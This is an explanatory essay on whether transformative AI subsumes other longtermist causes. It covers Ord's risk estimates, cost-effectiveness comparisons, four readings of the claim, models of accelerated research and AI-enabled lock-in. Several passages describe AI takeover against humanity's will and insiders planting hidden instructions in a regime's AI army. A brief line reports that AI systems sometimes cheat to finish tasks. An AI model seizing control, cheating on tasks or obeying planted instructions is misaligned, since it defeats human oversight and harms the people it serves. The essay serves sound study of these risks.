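# The argument that transformative AI subsumes all other longtermist causes

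## Longtermism, its causes and transformative AI

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Many of its supporters belong to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and careers do the most good. The problems they have worked on, which they call causes, include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change, the quality of institutions, and artificial intelligence. Some longtermists now hold that advanced AI will change the world so thoroughly that each of the other causes becomes a question about how the arrival of AI goes. Judging that claim requires knowing why longtermists care about the far future and how they came to rank one cause above another.

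### Why the far future matters

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a stronger thesis than the one above, that "impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today". By the far future they mean roughly everything more than a century away. The dispute about AI arises for anyone who gives the far future serious weight and wants to know how to help, whether or not they accept the stronger thesis.

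The argument starts from the size of the future. Humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future beings, which is the average over possible futures weighted by their probability. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, their low estimate is 10¹⁸, and their restricted estimate, for readers who give no credence to space settlement or conscious digital minds, is 10¹⁴. Because these are averages, a small chance of a very large future raises them a lot.

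The next premise is the moral claim that those lives count. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley write in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. Anyone who discounts future welfare merely because it is future will reject this. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years away counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument. They report a near-consensus among moral philosophers for a rate of zero, but in a survey they cite, only 38 per cent of economists with expertise in discounting agreed.

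The remaining premise, that people alive now can predictably affect the far future, attracts the most doubt, because the effects of most actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill call this general worry the washing-out hypothesis and accept that it holds for some decisions. They respond by looking for what they call persistent states, which are conditions the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. If the world has not yet settled into one of several such states, and some are much better than others, then an action that changes the odds of reaching each one has effects that do not wash out.

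### Preventing extinction and changing the trajectory

Extinction is the clearest persistent state, since humans would almost certainly not evolve a second time. One possible cause is an asteroid impact. In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey to find objects that might hit the Earth, and by 2012 it had tracked over 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, at a cost of $71 million. If one of the largest had been on course to hit the Earth, a warning would have given people time to try to deflect it and to stockpile food. These efforts could easily have failed, and Greaves and MacAskill assume they would cut the risk of extinction by only a twentieth. But a small cut matters for everyone who might live afterwards as well as for everyone alive. Even on the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point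 is worth as much as saving a million people.

The other route is trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is, made other than by preventing extinction. If a totalitarian world government came to power and never fell, people would go on existing, perhaps in great numbers, but their lives would be far worse than they could have been. Preventing that regime would improve all of those lives. Greaves and MacAskill mention such a government only in a note. Their worked examples both involve artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. In one, an authoritarian leader gets it first, uses AI police and an AI army to make rebellion impossible, and then hands power to an AI that shares his goals. The other is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its will.

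Greaves and MacAskill class AI takeover as a trajectory change, although popular accounts of it end with everyone dead. They reason that an AI in control would probably spread and run a large civilisation of its own, possibly of beings that matter morally. In 2026, replying to Hutchinson (2026) in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, MacAskill added that keeping some humans alive would take a tiny share of a superintelligent system's resources, so a slight motive would be enough. He puts the chance that the human species survives past 2100 after a takeover above 50 per cent and perhaps at 80. Another commenter thought extinction more likely.

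The distinction matters because the two routes depend on different moral assumptions. On a person-affecting view, roughly the view that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, extinction deprives no future person of anything, because those people never exist. The far-future case for preventing extinction then largely disappears. The case for trajectory change remains, since a large population exists either way and differs only in how well it fares.

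Hutchinson finds it very hard to believe that anyone can predictably shape values or governments over millions of years, whereas extinction is clearly permanent. But she grants that preventing extinction this decade achieves little for the long run if humanity dies out a few decades later, so the long-term value of preventing extinction, too, depends on the risk falling and staying low.

### The causes, and Ord's estimates

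Before AI came to dominate, longtermists spread their attention fairly widely. In 2020, the organisation 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to do good, recommended seven problems, with AI already first. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) lists them as AI, catastrophic biological risks, nuclear security, extreme climate change, research into global priorities, building the effective altruism movement, and better decision-making in institutions.

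The same year, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a survey of existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's value. Ord describes this loss as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and includes an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. He gave his best guess at the chance that each danger would cause such a catastrophe within a hundred years.

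| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human origin, such as nanotechnology or dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
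| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

An AI system is "unaligned" if it does not pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Ord explained the AI figure to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He thought it about 50 per cent likely that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about 20 per cent likely that, if they did, humanity would lose control of its future, which gives a combined chance of about 10 per cent. He also assumed that the world would recognise these dangers and act on them. If it mostly ignored them, his total for existential risk would be nearer 1 in 3.

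Ord presents these estimates as his own judgements and says that each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA suspects that even this is too confident for events with so little evidence behind them, and points out that the largest estimate, 1 in 10 for AI, is ambiguous. Ord mostly describes an AI that seizes control, but it is unclear whether his estimate also covers an AI that faithfully serves a power-hungry owner. Someone who thinks the second danger is serious and that Ord left it out should put the total risk from AI higher than he did.

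Ord has since revised his view of several of the risks, though he gave no new numbers and said that none of the estimates had moved very far. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered and better evidence had made extreme warming less likely for any given amount of carbon. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the withdrawal of the field's biggest private funder. He called the picture for pandemics and for AI mixed. On AI, he worried about the race between large companies but welcomed governments' new interest. He also thought the shift from game-playing programs to language models had helped in one respect, since language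 models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, though the problem of making them care about those values remains. He noted that language models are not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals by taking actions), but he expected people to build agents out of them, as developers have since done.

### How longtermists compare causes

Ord's table puts AI well ahead, at about three fifths of the total. But it measures only how large each problem is, and a large problem may be a poor place to put the next dollar. Effective altruists therefore ask about three properties of a cause. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is how far extra effort would go towards solving it, and neglectedness is how little effort it already receives. Stated precisely, the three multiply:

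good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

Neglectedness affects the last factor, because a dollar is a bigger proportional increase in a small budget than in a large one. The product is the value of work at the margin, meaning the good that the next dollar or worker would do, which can differ greatly from the average good done so far. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the future, the Spaceguard Survey bought the equivalent of at least 500 million lives per $100. Finding the few large asteroids that may remain would cost up to $1.2 billion and buy the equivalent of about 300,000 lives per $100, which is still a great deal but less than a thousandth as much.

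They make the same kind of calculation for other causes. The table gives the expected lives saved, or an equivalent benefit, per $100 under each of their three estimates of how many beings will exist in the future. For malaria bednets, their benchmark for helping people now, it gives only the near-term benefit.

| Spending | Main (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
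| Health systems, against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, AI is the only far-future cause that beats bednets. But AI spending is about 5,000 times as cost-effective as pandemic spending in every column, because the size of the future cancels out when two longtermist causes are compared, leaving only assumptions about risk and cost. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1 per cent or more and the chance of extinction by pandemic at about 1 in 22,000, which accounts for a factor of 22. The remaining factor of 250 comes from cost. They suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1 per cent of AI catastrophes, and that the same proportional cut in pandemic risk would take $250 billion.

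Neither cost estimate is reliable. They say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI, and the pandemic figure is a deliberately cautious estimate for strengthening healthcare in general, not for measures aimed at the worst outbreaks. Ord's estimates would also shrink the first factor from 22 to 3. The calculation gives some reason to favour AI for additional spending as of 2021, but reasonable changes to two of its inputs could close much of the gap.

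AI safety has also become less neglected since then. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill could name only one major foundation that focused on AI safety and policy, and it spent under $30 million a year on them. Hutchinson observes that more people now work on alignment, which is some reason to think that one more would add less. Even for longtermism as a whole, it is unsettled how far returns fall as funding grows. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether their thesis would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, finds that the standard arguments establish a minimal view but not more expansive ones, and leaves open which is more plausible.

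### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could qualify without being superintelligent if enough copies of it did enough of the world's ordinary work. The AI transition is the period in which people develop such AI and society adapts to it.

As of October 2026, no system has had effects on that scale, and people disagree about when one will. In May 2026, Hutchinson described AI that can accurately work out what a user wants from a short, vague request, and progress that has been continuous and "medium-fast". She added that when a system's aims differ from the user's, the reason is often easy to understand, as when it cheats to finish a task.

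Longtermists' priorities have already shifted toward AI. In February 2026 MacAskill asked people at a summit on existential security to rank nine areas for a highly capable person to work on. The use of AI to concentrate human power came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on knowledge and decision-making tied for third with the governance of the world after human-level AI. Biological risk came fifth, and nuclear war and climate change were not among the nine. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of those attending.

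## What the claim says: four readings

A longtermist can rank AI first, as the people MacAskill polled did, and still think that work on pandemics does as much good as it ever did. People who say that AI subsumes the other causes mean more than this, but they do not all mean the same thing. Versions of the claim go back more than twenty-five years.

### How the claim developed

The earliest versions concern the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* recounts a 1999 forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. He expected a catastrophe from nanotechnology, meaning machinery built atom by atom, between 2003 and 2015, and he put the chance that it would cause human extinction above 70 per cent. To prevent this, he proposed rushing the development of "friendly AI", which is AI with goals that are good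 for humanity. No such catastrophe happened in that period.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argued that a superintelligence could solve, or help to solve, almost any problem, including disease, poverty and environmental destruction. He also thought that if people can build one, they probably will sooner or later, so humanity will have to face that risk. If superintelligence arrives before nanotechnology and goes well, it may remove the danger from nanotechnology, whereas in the reverse order humanity has to survive both. He concluded that the way to minimise the total risk was to build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible.

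Bostrom's argument assumes that the risk from superintelligence is the same whenever it arrives. Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction and superintelligence a 20 per cent risk. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 per cent. But if the delay gives researchers time to cut the risk from superintelligence to 10 per cent, the chance becomes 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent, and it is better for nanotechnology to come first. With these made-up numbers, any delay that brings the AI risk below about 16 per cent reverses Bostrom's conclusion.

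Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the subject in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he treated AI both as a risk and as a remedy for other risks. He compared technologies by asking whether success with one would help people cope with the other. He argued that friendly AI would help people manage nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would supply more computing power, making AI easier to build but no safer. He therefore preferred AI to come first, other things being equal. He made an exception for technologies that raise human intelligence, because smarter people would find it easier to build friendly AI, though he doubted that such technologies would arrive in time. So he already accepted that progress in another field could matter through its effect on AI.

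Claims about priorities addressed how to divide a budget, which an argument about the order of technologies does not. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, worked on a scenario that the mathematician I. J. Good had foreseen in 1965. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes it as one in which machines smart enough to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) held that work on the far future through friendly AI is "overwhelmingly important". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider audience.

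In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in human history, largely because of AI. The idea soon affected how the effective altruism movement recruited. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, quotes June 2022 advice from Claire Zabel, also of Open Philanthropy, that recruiters should talk more about existential risk, transformative technology and the "most important century" hypothesis, and less about effective altruism and longtermism. The advice makes sense if transformative AI is near, because people can then care how AI goes without having a view about the distant future. MacAskill agrees that longtermism matters less to the argument than it used to, though he thinks recruiters have since moved too far from effective altruism.

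Other advocates have turned the idea into career advice for longtermists. They argue that a longtermist should want humanity to survive and the things people value, such as wealth, knowledge and happy lives, to grow as fast as possible. A superintelligence could kill everyone, or it could serve human goals and enormously speed up that growth. It might also have its own goals and do no harm, but these advocates expect AI to be either extremely good or extremely bad, so they think nobody can be neutral about it. They reject spreading effort over several causes because they think no other cause has stakes this large, and that AI would remain the best cause even after people had taken its best opportunities. They admit that the argument depends on how dangerous engineered pandemics are, but they think a disease is very unlikely to cause extinction, partly because as few as a thousand survivors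 might be enough to repopulate the world.

Some proponents add the stronger claim that AI will soon transform whatever a person cares about, including poverty, health and animal welfare as well as the longtermist causes. They conclude that everyone should work on something connected with AI. This claim needs a separate argument. The enormous stakes of AI do not show that it will change how people control malaria, and AI could change malaria control completely even if the stakes were smaller.

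In MacAskill's version, AI is a set of predictions about the world that bear on most of the things people care about, and it is a mistake to see it as one cause among others. On this view, someone who works on global poverty, for example, should ask how the AI transition could benefit poor people as much as possible.

### The four readings

These statements contain four claims.

| Reading | What it claims | What it would mean for someone funding pandemic monitoring |
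|---|---|---|
| Outweighing | AI work does more good than other work, which keeps its own value | Monitoring is as useful as before, but the money would do more good in AI |
| Undercutting | AI removes most of the value of work on other causes | Most of the expected benefit will never come, or will come without the project |
| Mediation | Other work affects the far future only through its effect on the AI transition | For the long run, monitoring matters only if it helps the transition go well |
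| Reframing | Every cause remains, but its main question becomes how AI alters it | Pandemic work continues, with projects chosen for a world that has advanced AI |

Bostrom's remark that superintelligence could solve almost any problem points towards undercutting, the career advice relies on outweighing, and MacAskill's point about predictions is a form of reframing. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* makes the reframing argument directly. It criticises the movement for splitting into people who work on AI safety because they expect transformative AI and people who work on other causes as if it were not coming. It argues that the second group should ask whether their projects would still be worth doing once AI has changed economies and governments, but explicitly says it is not calling for everyone to work on AI safety.

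Undercutting is a matter of degree, and people argue for it in three ways. One is that aligned AI will solve the other problems. Another is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, after which the other problems no longer exist. The remaining one is that AI will change the world so much that today's plans will be useless, so people should save their money and wait. The first two are easy to combine in a rough formula for the share of its value that a project keeps, counting only benefits that would come after advanced AI arrives:

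share kept = (1 − q) × (1 − s) × m

Here q is the chance that an AI catastrophe makes the problem irrelevant, s is the chance that AI otherwise solves the problem without the project's help, and m is the factor by which AI changes the problem's size if it does not solve it. If q is 10 per cent, which was Ord's estimate for unaligned AI, the risk of catastrophe alone reduces the project to 90 per cent of its original value. If there is also an even chance that AI solves the problem, the project keeps 45 per cent. But if AI triples the size of the problem in the cases where it does not solve it, the project's value rises to 135 per cent of the original. The values of s and m are only illustrations. The chance that AI solves the problem is not enough to establish undercutting, because AI can enlarge the problem enough to offset that chance.

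Someone can accept any one of the four readings and reject the other three. A monitoring network can illustrate this. It sequences genetic material in sewage and samples from travellers so that health authorities notice a new pathogen before many people fall ill.

Suppose advanced AI neither causes pandemics nor helps to stop them, and the network keeps protecting people from extinction long after the AI transition. Then AI does not reduce the network's value or change how it should be designed, and part of the network's effect on the far future has nothing to do with AI. Outweighing can still be true, because the risk from AI may be larger or cheaper to reduce. Greaves and MacAskill's cost-effectiveness figures are a comparison of this kind, since they favour AI but do not depend on AI changing what health systems can do.

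Now suppose that the network would take fifteen years to build, and that within ten years AI systems will be able to design a vaccine within days of any outbreak. Undercutting holds, since the network would lose most of its value before it opened. Reframing fails because people would have so little left to do about pandemics. Mediation also fails if, after the transition, the network would still catch a few dangerous outbreaks that the AI systems missed. Outweighing fails if nobody knows how to make AI safer, because the network would do more good with a tenth of its value than AI safety work that achieves nothing.

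Mediation can be true without the other readings. Suppose humanity would recover fully from any pandemic except one that struck while governments were negotiating limits on advanced AI, because that outbreak might end the talks and start a race to build AI faster. The network's whole long-run value would then come from protecting those talks. That value could be as great as the value of AI safety research. AI would not have undercut the network, since the arrival of AI would be the reason the network had this value. Engineers would still build the same network that they would have built without AI.

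Finally, suppose AI lets many more people design pathogens unlike any known one. The network then has to detect threats that resemble nothing in its databases, so its planners mainly need to ask how AI changes the danger and the tools for detecting it. This is the reframing reading. The network is worth at least as much as before and may do as much good per dollar as AI safety work. If it still prevents extinction centuries later, it affects the far future directly.

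Mediation is harder to pin down than the other readings. If a pandemic killed everyone before anyone built transformative AI, the transition would never happen, so supporters of mediation can count preventing that pandemic as an effect on the transition. This protects the reading from a counterexample, but mediation then no longer gives a reason to move money away from pandemic work.

### From the AI transition to AI safety work alone

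Many people draw a much narrower conclusion from the claim, which is that only AI safety work is worth doing. Critics have set out the argument for that conclusion in three premises:

1. The value of the future passes through the AI transition, and other causes have no significant effect on it by any other route.
2. If that is so, the only effective work is work that makes the transition go well.
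3. The only work that makes the transition go well is direct work on AI safety, such as alignment research.

On this reading, direct work on AI safety is the only effective work. The critics who state the argument this way admit that it is stronger than most supporters need, since someone can think AI work is the most important kind without thinking other work is useless.

The first premise is the mediation reading. It concerns the future, so "effective" in the second premise can only mean effective for the long run. An insecticide-treated bednet lasts about three years and saves lives in that time whether or not the long-run future depends on AI. The argument is therefore no reason to stop buying bednets, unless the donor already thinks that only the long run matters or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

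The third premise narrows the conclusion to AI safety, and it is hard to defend. AI systems learn from text that people write and act for the people who control them, so persuading people that animal suffering matters can affect how AI systems treat animals, and therefore how well the transition goes. A pandemic monitoring network would give governments practice in sharing information and responding together, which they could use in an emergency caused by AI. Direct safety work, meanwhile, might not help. Some people worry that attention to the risks of AI has encouraged people to found and fund AI companies, which may have brought the dangers closer.

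Without the third premise, the other two support a different conclusion: the only effective work is whatever helps the transition go well, in any field. That is a reason to widen the AI agenda. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI takeover as one of several challenges that rapid AI progress would bring, along with the seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence and new weapons such as drone swarms. MacAskill would add work on democracy, space governance and the moral status of AI systems. People who accept the same two premises can therefore disagree about whether longtermists should concentrate on alignment or work on a wider range of problems.

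A supporter of the narrow conclusion can weaken the third premise to the claim that direct safety work improves the transition more than any other work does. This is more plausible, but no argument about what the future's value depends on can settle it. The supporter needs to estimate how much alignment research, pandemic monitoring, animal advocacy and everything else that might help would each improve the transition for the same money.

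### The objection that outweighing is enough

The critics of undercutting presented this analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and one reader replied that they had addressed the wrong question. The reader thought the main reason to favour AI work is that AI is a very big deal, and that if other projects are almost always less important than AI projects, it makes no difference whether AI also reduces their value. The reader agreed that plenty of other work is about as valuable as before, but thought this did nothing to defend it.

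The critics answered that they had chosen the narrower question because it was manageable. They accepted that this question would not matter if AI never undercut other projects but always outweighed them. They doubted that it always does, for two reasons. First, some very large opportunities, perhaps in factory farming or climate change, may involve problems that advanced AI would do little to solve. Second, AI may make some projects far more valuable. For example, the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is now knowing how, so controls on the sale of ingredients do only moderate good. If AI supplies the knowledge, the ingredients become the main obstacle and the controls become much more important. The reader granted that AI undercuts some projects but was generally sceptical that it would make others look much better.

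The reader is right that outweighing is a separate claim, and that showing a project keeps its value does not show that it is the best use of the money. But outweighing then rests on comparisons of cost-effectiveness, and the one that Greaves and MacAskill make depends on unreliable cost estimates. The example of weapon ingredients also shows that the value of a project outside AI can depend on what AI does, so an estimate from before the advance of AI may be the wrong figure to use when comparing that project with an AI project.

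A funder who makes these comparisons carefully may still end up funding mostly AI projects. MacAskill's example is Y Combinator, which invests in the start-ups it expects to earn the most, in any industry. He says that about 90 per cent of its recent choices have been AI companies, though the only published figure he could find was "over 50%" for early 2024. Y Combinator could still change its mix as soon as a better opportunity appeared in another industry, whereas a funder who had written off every cause except AI could not.

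### When every project counts as AI work

The claim that AI subsumes other causes is easiest to defend when "AI work" is defined broadly. Advocates who urge longtermists to take up AI careers include in that category project management, writing fiction about plausible AI futures, studying psychology, building political influence and earning a lot of money to give away. If animal advocacy also counts because it affects what AI systems learn, and climate policy counts because richer and calmer countries may handle AI better, almost nothing is excluded. The claim would then be true, but people could accept it without changing what they work on.

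If "AI work" is defined narrowly as alignment research, the claim implies that people should change what they do, but it depends on the third premise, that nothing else helps the transition go well. A supporter who defends the broad claim when challenged but bases advice on the narrow one has not argued for either.

The broad definition also makes it easy for people to defend the work they already do, because nearly any project has some conceivable effect on the AI transition and the people running it have an incentive to look for one. Another reader of the same forum discussion raised this worry. That reader would be surprised if the most important causes were much the same whether or not transformative AI is close, and feared that people would ask only whether their current work had become useless, when they should ask whether other work would do much more good. The critics replied in part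 that they wanted more careful evaluation of projects both inside and outside AI. Elsewhere they make clear that in saying biosecurity would help the transition, they do not mean it is the best way to help.

A better test is whether the claim changes how a specific project ranks against others that the same money could fund. Applying it takes two estimates of how much good each project would do, one assuming that transformative AI is a remote prospect and one taking the AI transition into account, including the project's effect on it. If the ranking is the same under both, the claim has made no difference to the decision, however much the projects have to do with AI.

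AI could change which pandemic projects should come first. Germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and better air filters could prevent many infections but would take many years to install widely. Early-warning systems and plans to scale up the response to an outbreak can bring benefits sooner. A commenter on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* argues that if AI is likely to make engineered pandemics more probable within the next few years, funders should shift from the slower projects to the quicker ones. The commenter makes a similar point about climate change, where adaptation would become more important relative to cutting emissions. In both cases the problem as a whole may matter as much as before, and only the choice of project changes. This supports reframing, but it does not show that a funder should leave pandemic work for AI safety. That would take a direct comparison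 between early warning and the best AI project the same money could buy.

Shrimp welfare is a case where the order may not change. Another commenter on the same post favours a charity that persuades producers to stun shrimp electrically before killing them. The commenter estimates that certainty that the world would end in ten years would halve the charity's cost-effectiveness, but would still rate it orders of magnitude above the best work in global health or AI safety. That rating depends on how much shrimp suffering matters, and many people would reject it for that reason. For anyone who accepts it, the money should go to the same charity even if the world were certain to end in ten years.

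## Whether the long-run future depends on the AI transition

The argument that only AI safety work is worth doing starts from the premise that the value of the far future depends on the AI transition. This requires advanced AI to change most of the world in a short time, and some of what people settle in that time to last. If the change were slow or confined to a few industries, many other events could also shape the future. Later generations could undo whatever the transition produced if none of it were lasting.

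### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the change would be fast. They imagine the scientific and technical progress of the century from 1925 compressed into ten years. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would have thought no faster, so it would have been like living through a century of normal progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

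They expect something similar because research depends on skilled thinking, which AI could make far more plentiful. They measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would be needed to make the same contribution. The table gives their growth figures.

| | Growth per year, early 2025 | Further growth possible over a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | 4.5 times | 10,000 times |
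| Efficiency of training methods | 3 times | 1,000 times |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5 times | 10,000 times |
| AI research effort | at least 25 times | 100 billion times |
| Human researchers | 1.04 times | 1.5 times |

The 25 is the product of the rows above it. More hardware and better methods together make training about 13 times more effective each year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round down to 10. They estimate that a tenfold gain in training also cuts the computing needed to run a model of fixed ability to about a tenth, so the same hardware can run ten times as many copies. Prices support this estimate, since text that cost $20 to produce with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in late 2022 cost about 4 cents by early 2025 with a better model. The amount of hardware for running models also grows 2.5 times a year, and 10 × 2.5 is 25.

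While AI can do only part of a researcher's job, progress is limited by how quickly people can do the rest, so this growth has a limited effect. The argument therefore depends on AI reaching parity, the point at which AI systems can do almost all the thinking that research requires and together contribute as much as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades, though their argument about speed does not depend on the date.

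A deliberately cautious scenario for the ten years after parity assumes that electricity shortages stop the growth of training runs, AI does not set off a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research, and the other trends slow by about 30 per cent. AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year, or ten million times over the decade.

Ten million times the effort would not bring ten million times the progress. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work, and discoveries get harder because people make the easy ones first. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model that allows for both:

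growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 represents duplication, and −2.4 represents the growing difficulty of discovery. When research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, roughly its average over the past century, technology improves by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. A century of progress in a decade needs ten times that rate. Research effort would have to jump to about 21.5 times its initial level, since 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10, and then grow by 40 per cent a year to maintain that rate as discoveries became harder. Over ten years, research effort would increase by a factor of a little over 600. In the cautious scenario it increases by a factor of ten million, which in this model produces more than 300 years of progress.

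### Where the speed argument is weakest

The cautious scenario's ten-million-fold increase is so much larger than the required 600-fold increase that moderate errors in the growth figures make little difference. The choice of model matters more, because research needs laboratories and materials as well as thought, and some experiments, such as drug trials, take a fixed time however many people analyse the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, but the increase in the cautious scenario is still a thousand times larger.

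MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention a less favourable model, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. In it, extra researchers gradually run out of useful things to do in parallel, and progress has to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. Growth rises with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount. Ten million times the effort produces growth of 19.6 per cent a year, more than ten times the model's normal rate of 1.5 per cent. But effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade. If it climbs steadily, growth averages about 11 per cent, which amounts to roughly 70 years of progress in ten, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case no longer seems clear on this model, though even 70 years of progress in ten would be far outside historical experience.

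They also expect the speed-up to be uneven, with faster progress in mathematics, computer science and fields that can rely on simulation, and slower progress in particle physics and drug development. Part of their answer to the worry about slow experiments is that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could arrive in a decade even if medicine stood still. That is a good answer about the amount of progress, but it does less to support the claim about the far future, because making an outcome permanent takes particular inventions, such as capable robots and AI systems whose goals people can check. For example, a century's worth of progress in mathematics without better robots would not give a dictator an automated army.

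A separate argument applies to robots. Once AI and machines can do nearly all the work in a factory, factories can build more factories without waiting for workers. A $100,000 robot that worked around the clock could earn about $225,000 a year after running costs and pay for itself in under six months. On the argument's illustrative figures, the stock of automated factories would double about every two and a half years. The forecast is for a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first machines. The whole forecast also assumes that countries and companies do not agree to slow down.

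### How an outcome could become permanent

Rapid change alone does not make its results permanent. The twentieth century changed quickly, and many of its regimes collapsed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines why past regimes failed to last and whether advanced AI would remove the causes. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It defines lock-in as the point when the long-run form of some feature of the world goes from uncertain to much less uncertain.

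Some states have fallen to outside enemies, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years. States have also changed course because rulers died, new technologies favoured new values, or soldiers or subjects rebelled. Rulers' deaths may matter less than they seem to, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

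The first step towards a permanent regime would be to stop depending on human supporters. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. The authoritarian leader in Greaves and MacAskill's example, with his AI police and AI army, would not have this weakness. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an insider who planted hidden instructions in the AI systems, or an enemy who hacked them, could take control of the whole army.

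The regime would then have to keep its AI systems loyal. People's convictions shift over a lifetime and between generations, but an AI system is data, and a computer can copy it exactly. If the regime keeps copies in many places, an earthquake or a fire destroys only some of them, and standard error-correction methods make accidental changes to the data extremely rare. A system that keeps learning might still drift from its original goals, so the regime could periodically restart the original copy and have it judge the behaviour of later ones. In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the US Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court.

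Rulers might also use AI-driven medicine to live indefinitely, or design the people who come after them. MacAskill expects that most beings created after AGI will be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator's subjects could then sincerely support the dictatorship, so the dictator would not need to spy on them.

Lock-in does not require a single ruler. Two countries could build their armies to obey a treaty and check each other's AI systems to confirm it. The treaty could then remain in force even if both governments came to regret it. Both sides would need to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, which MacAskill thinks is possible in principle but depends on future advances. A country could also bind itself irrevocably to retaliate after an attack.

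Settling space could fix a division of power for even longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that launching ten billion one-kilogram probes, about one for each galaxy within reach, at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. Each probe would need to carry only enough information and machinery to start a new civilisation. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think a settled star system may be easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever arrives first could keep it indefinitely, and the balance of power on Earth at the time of launch would carry over into the distant future.

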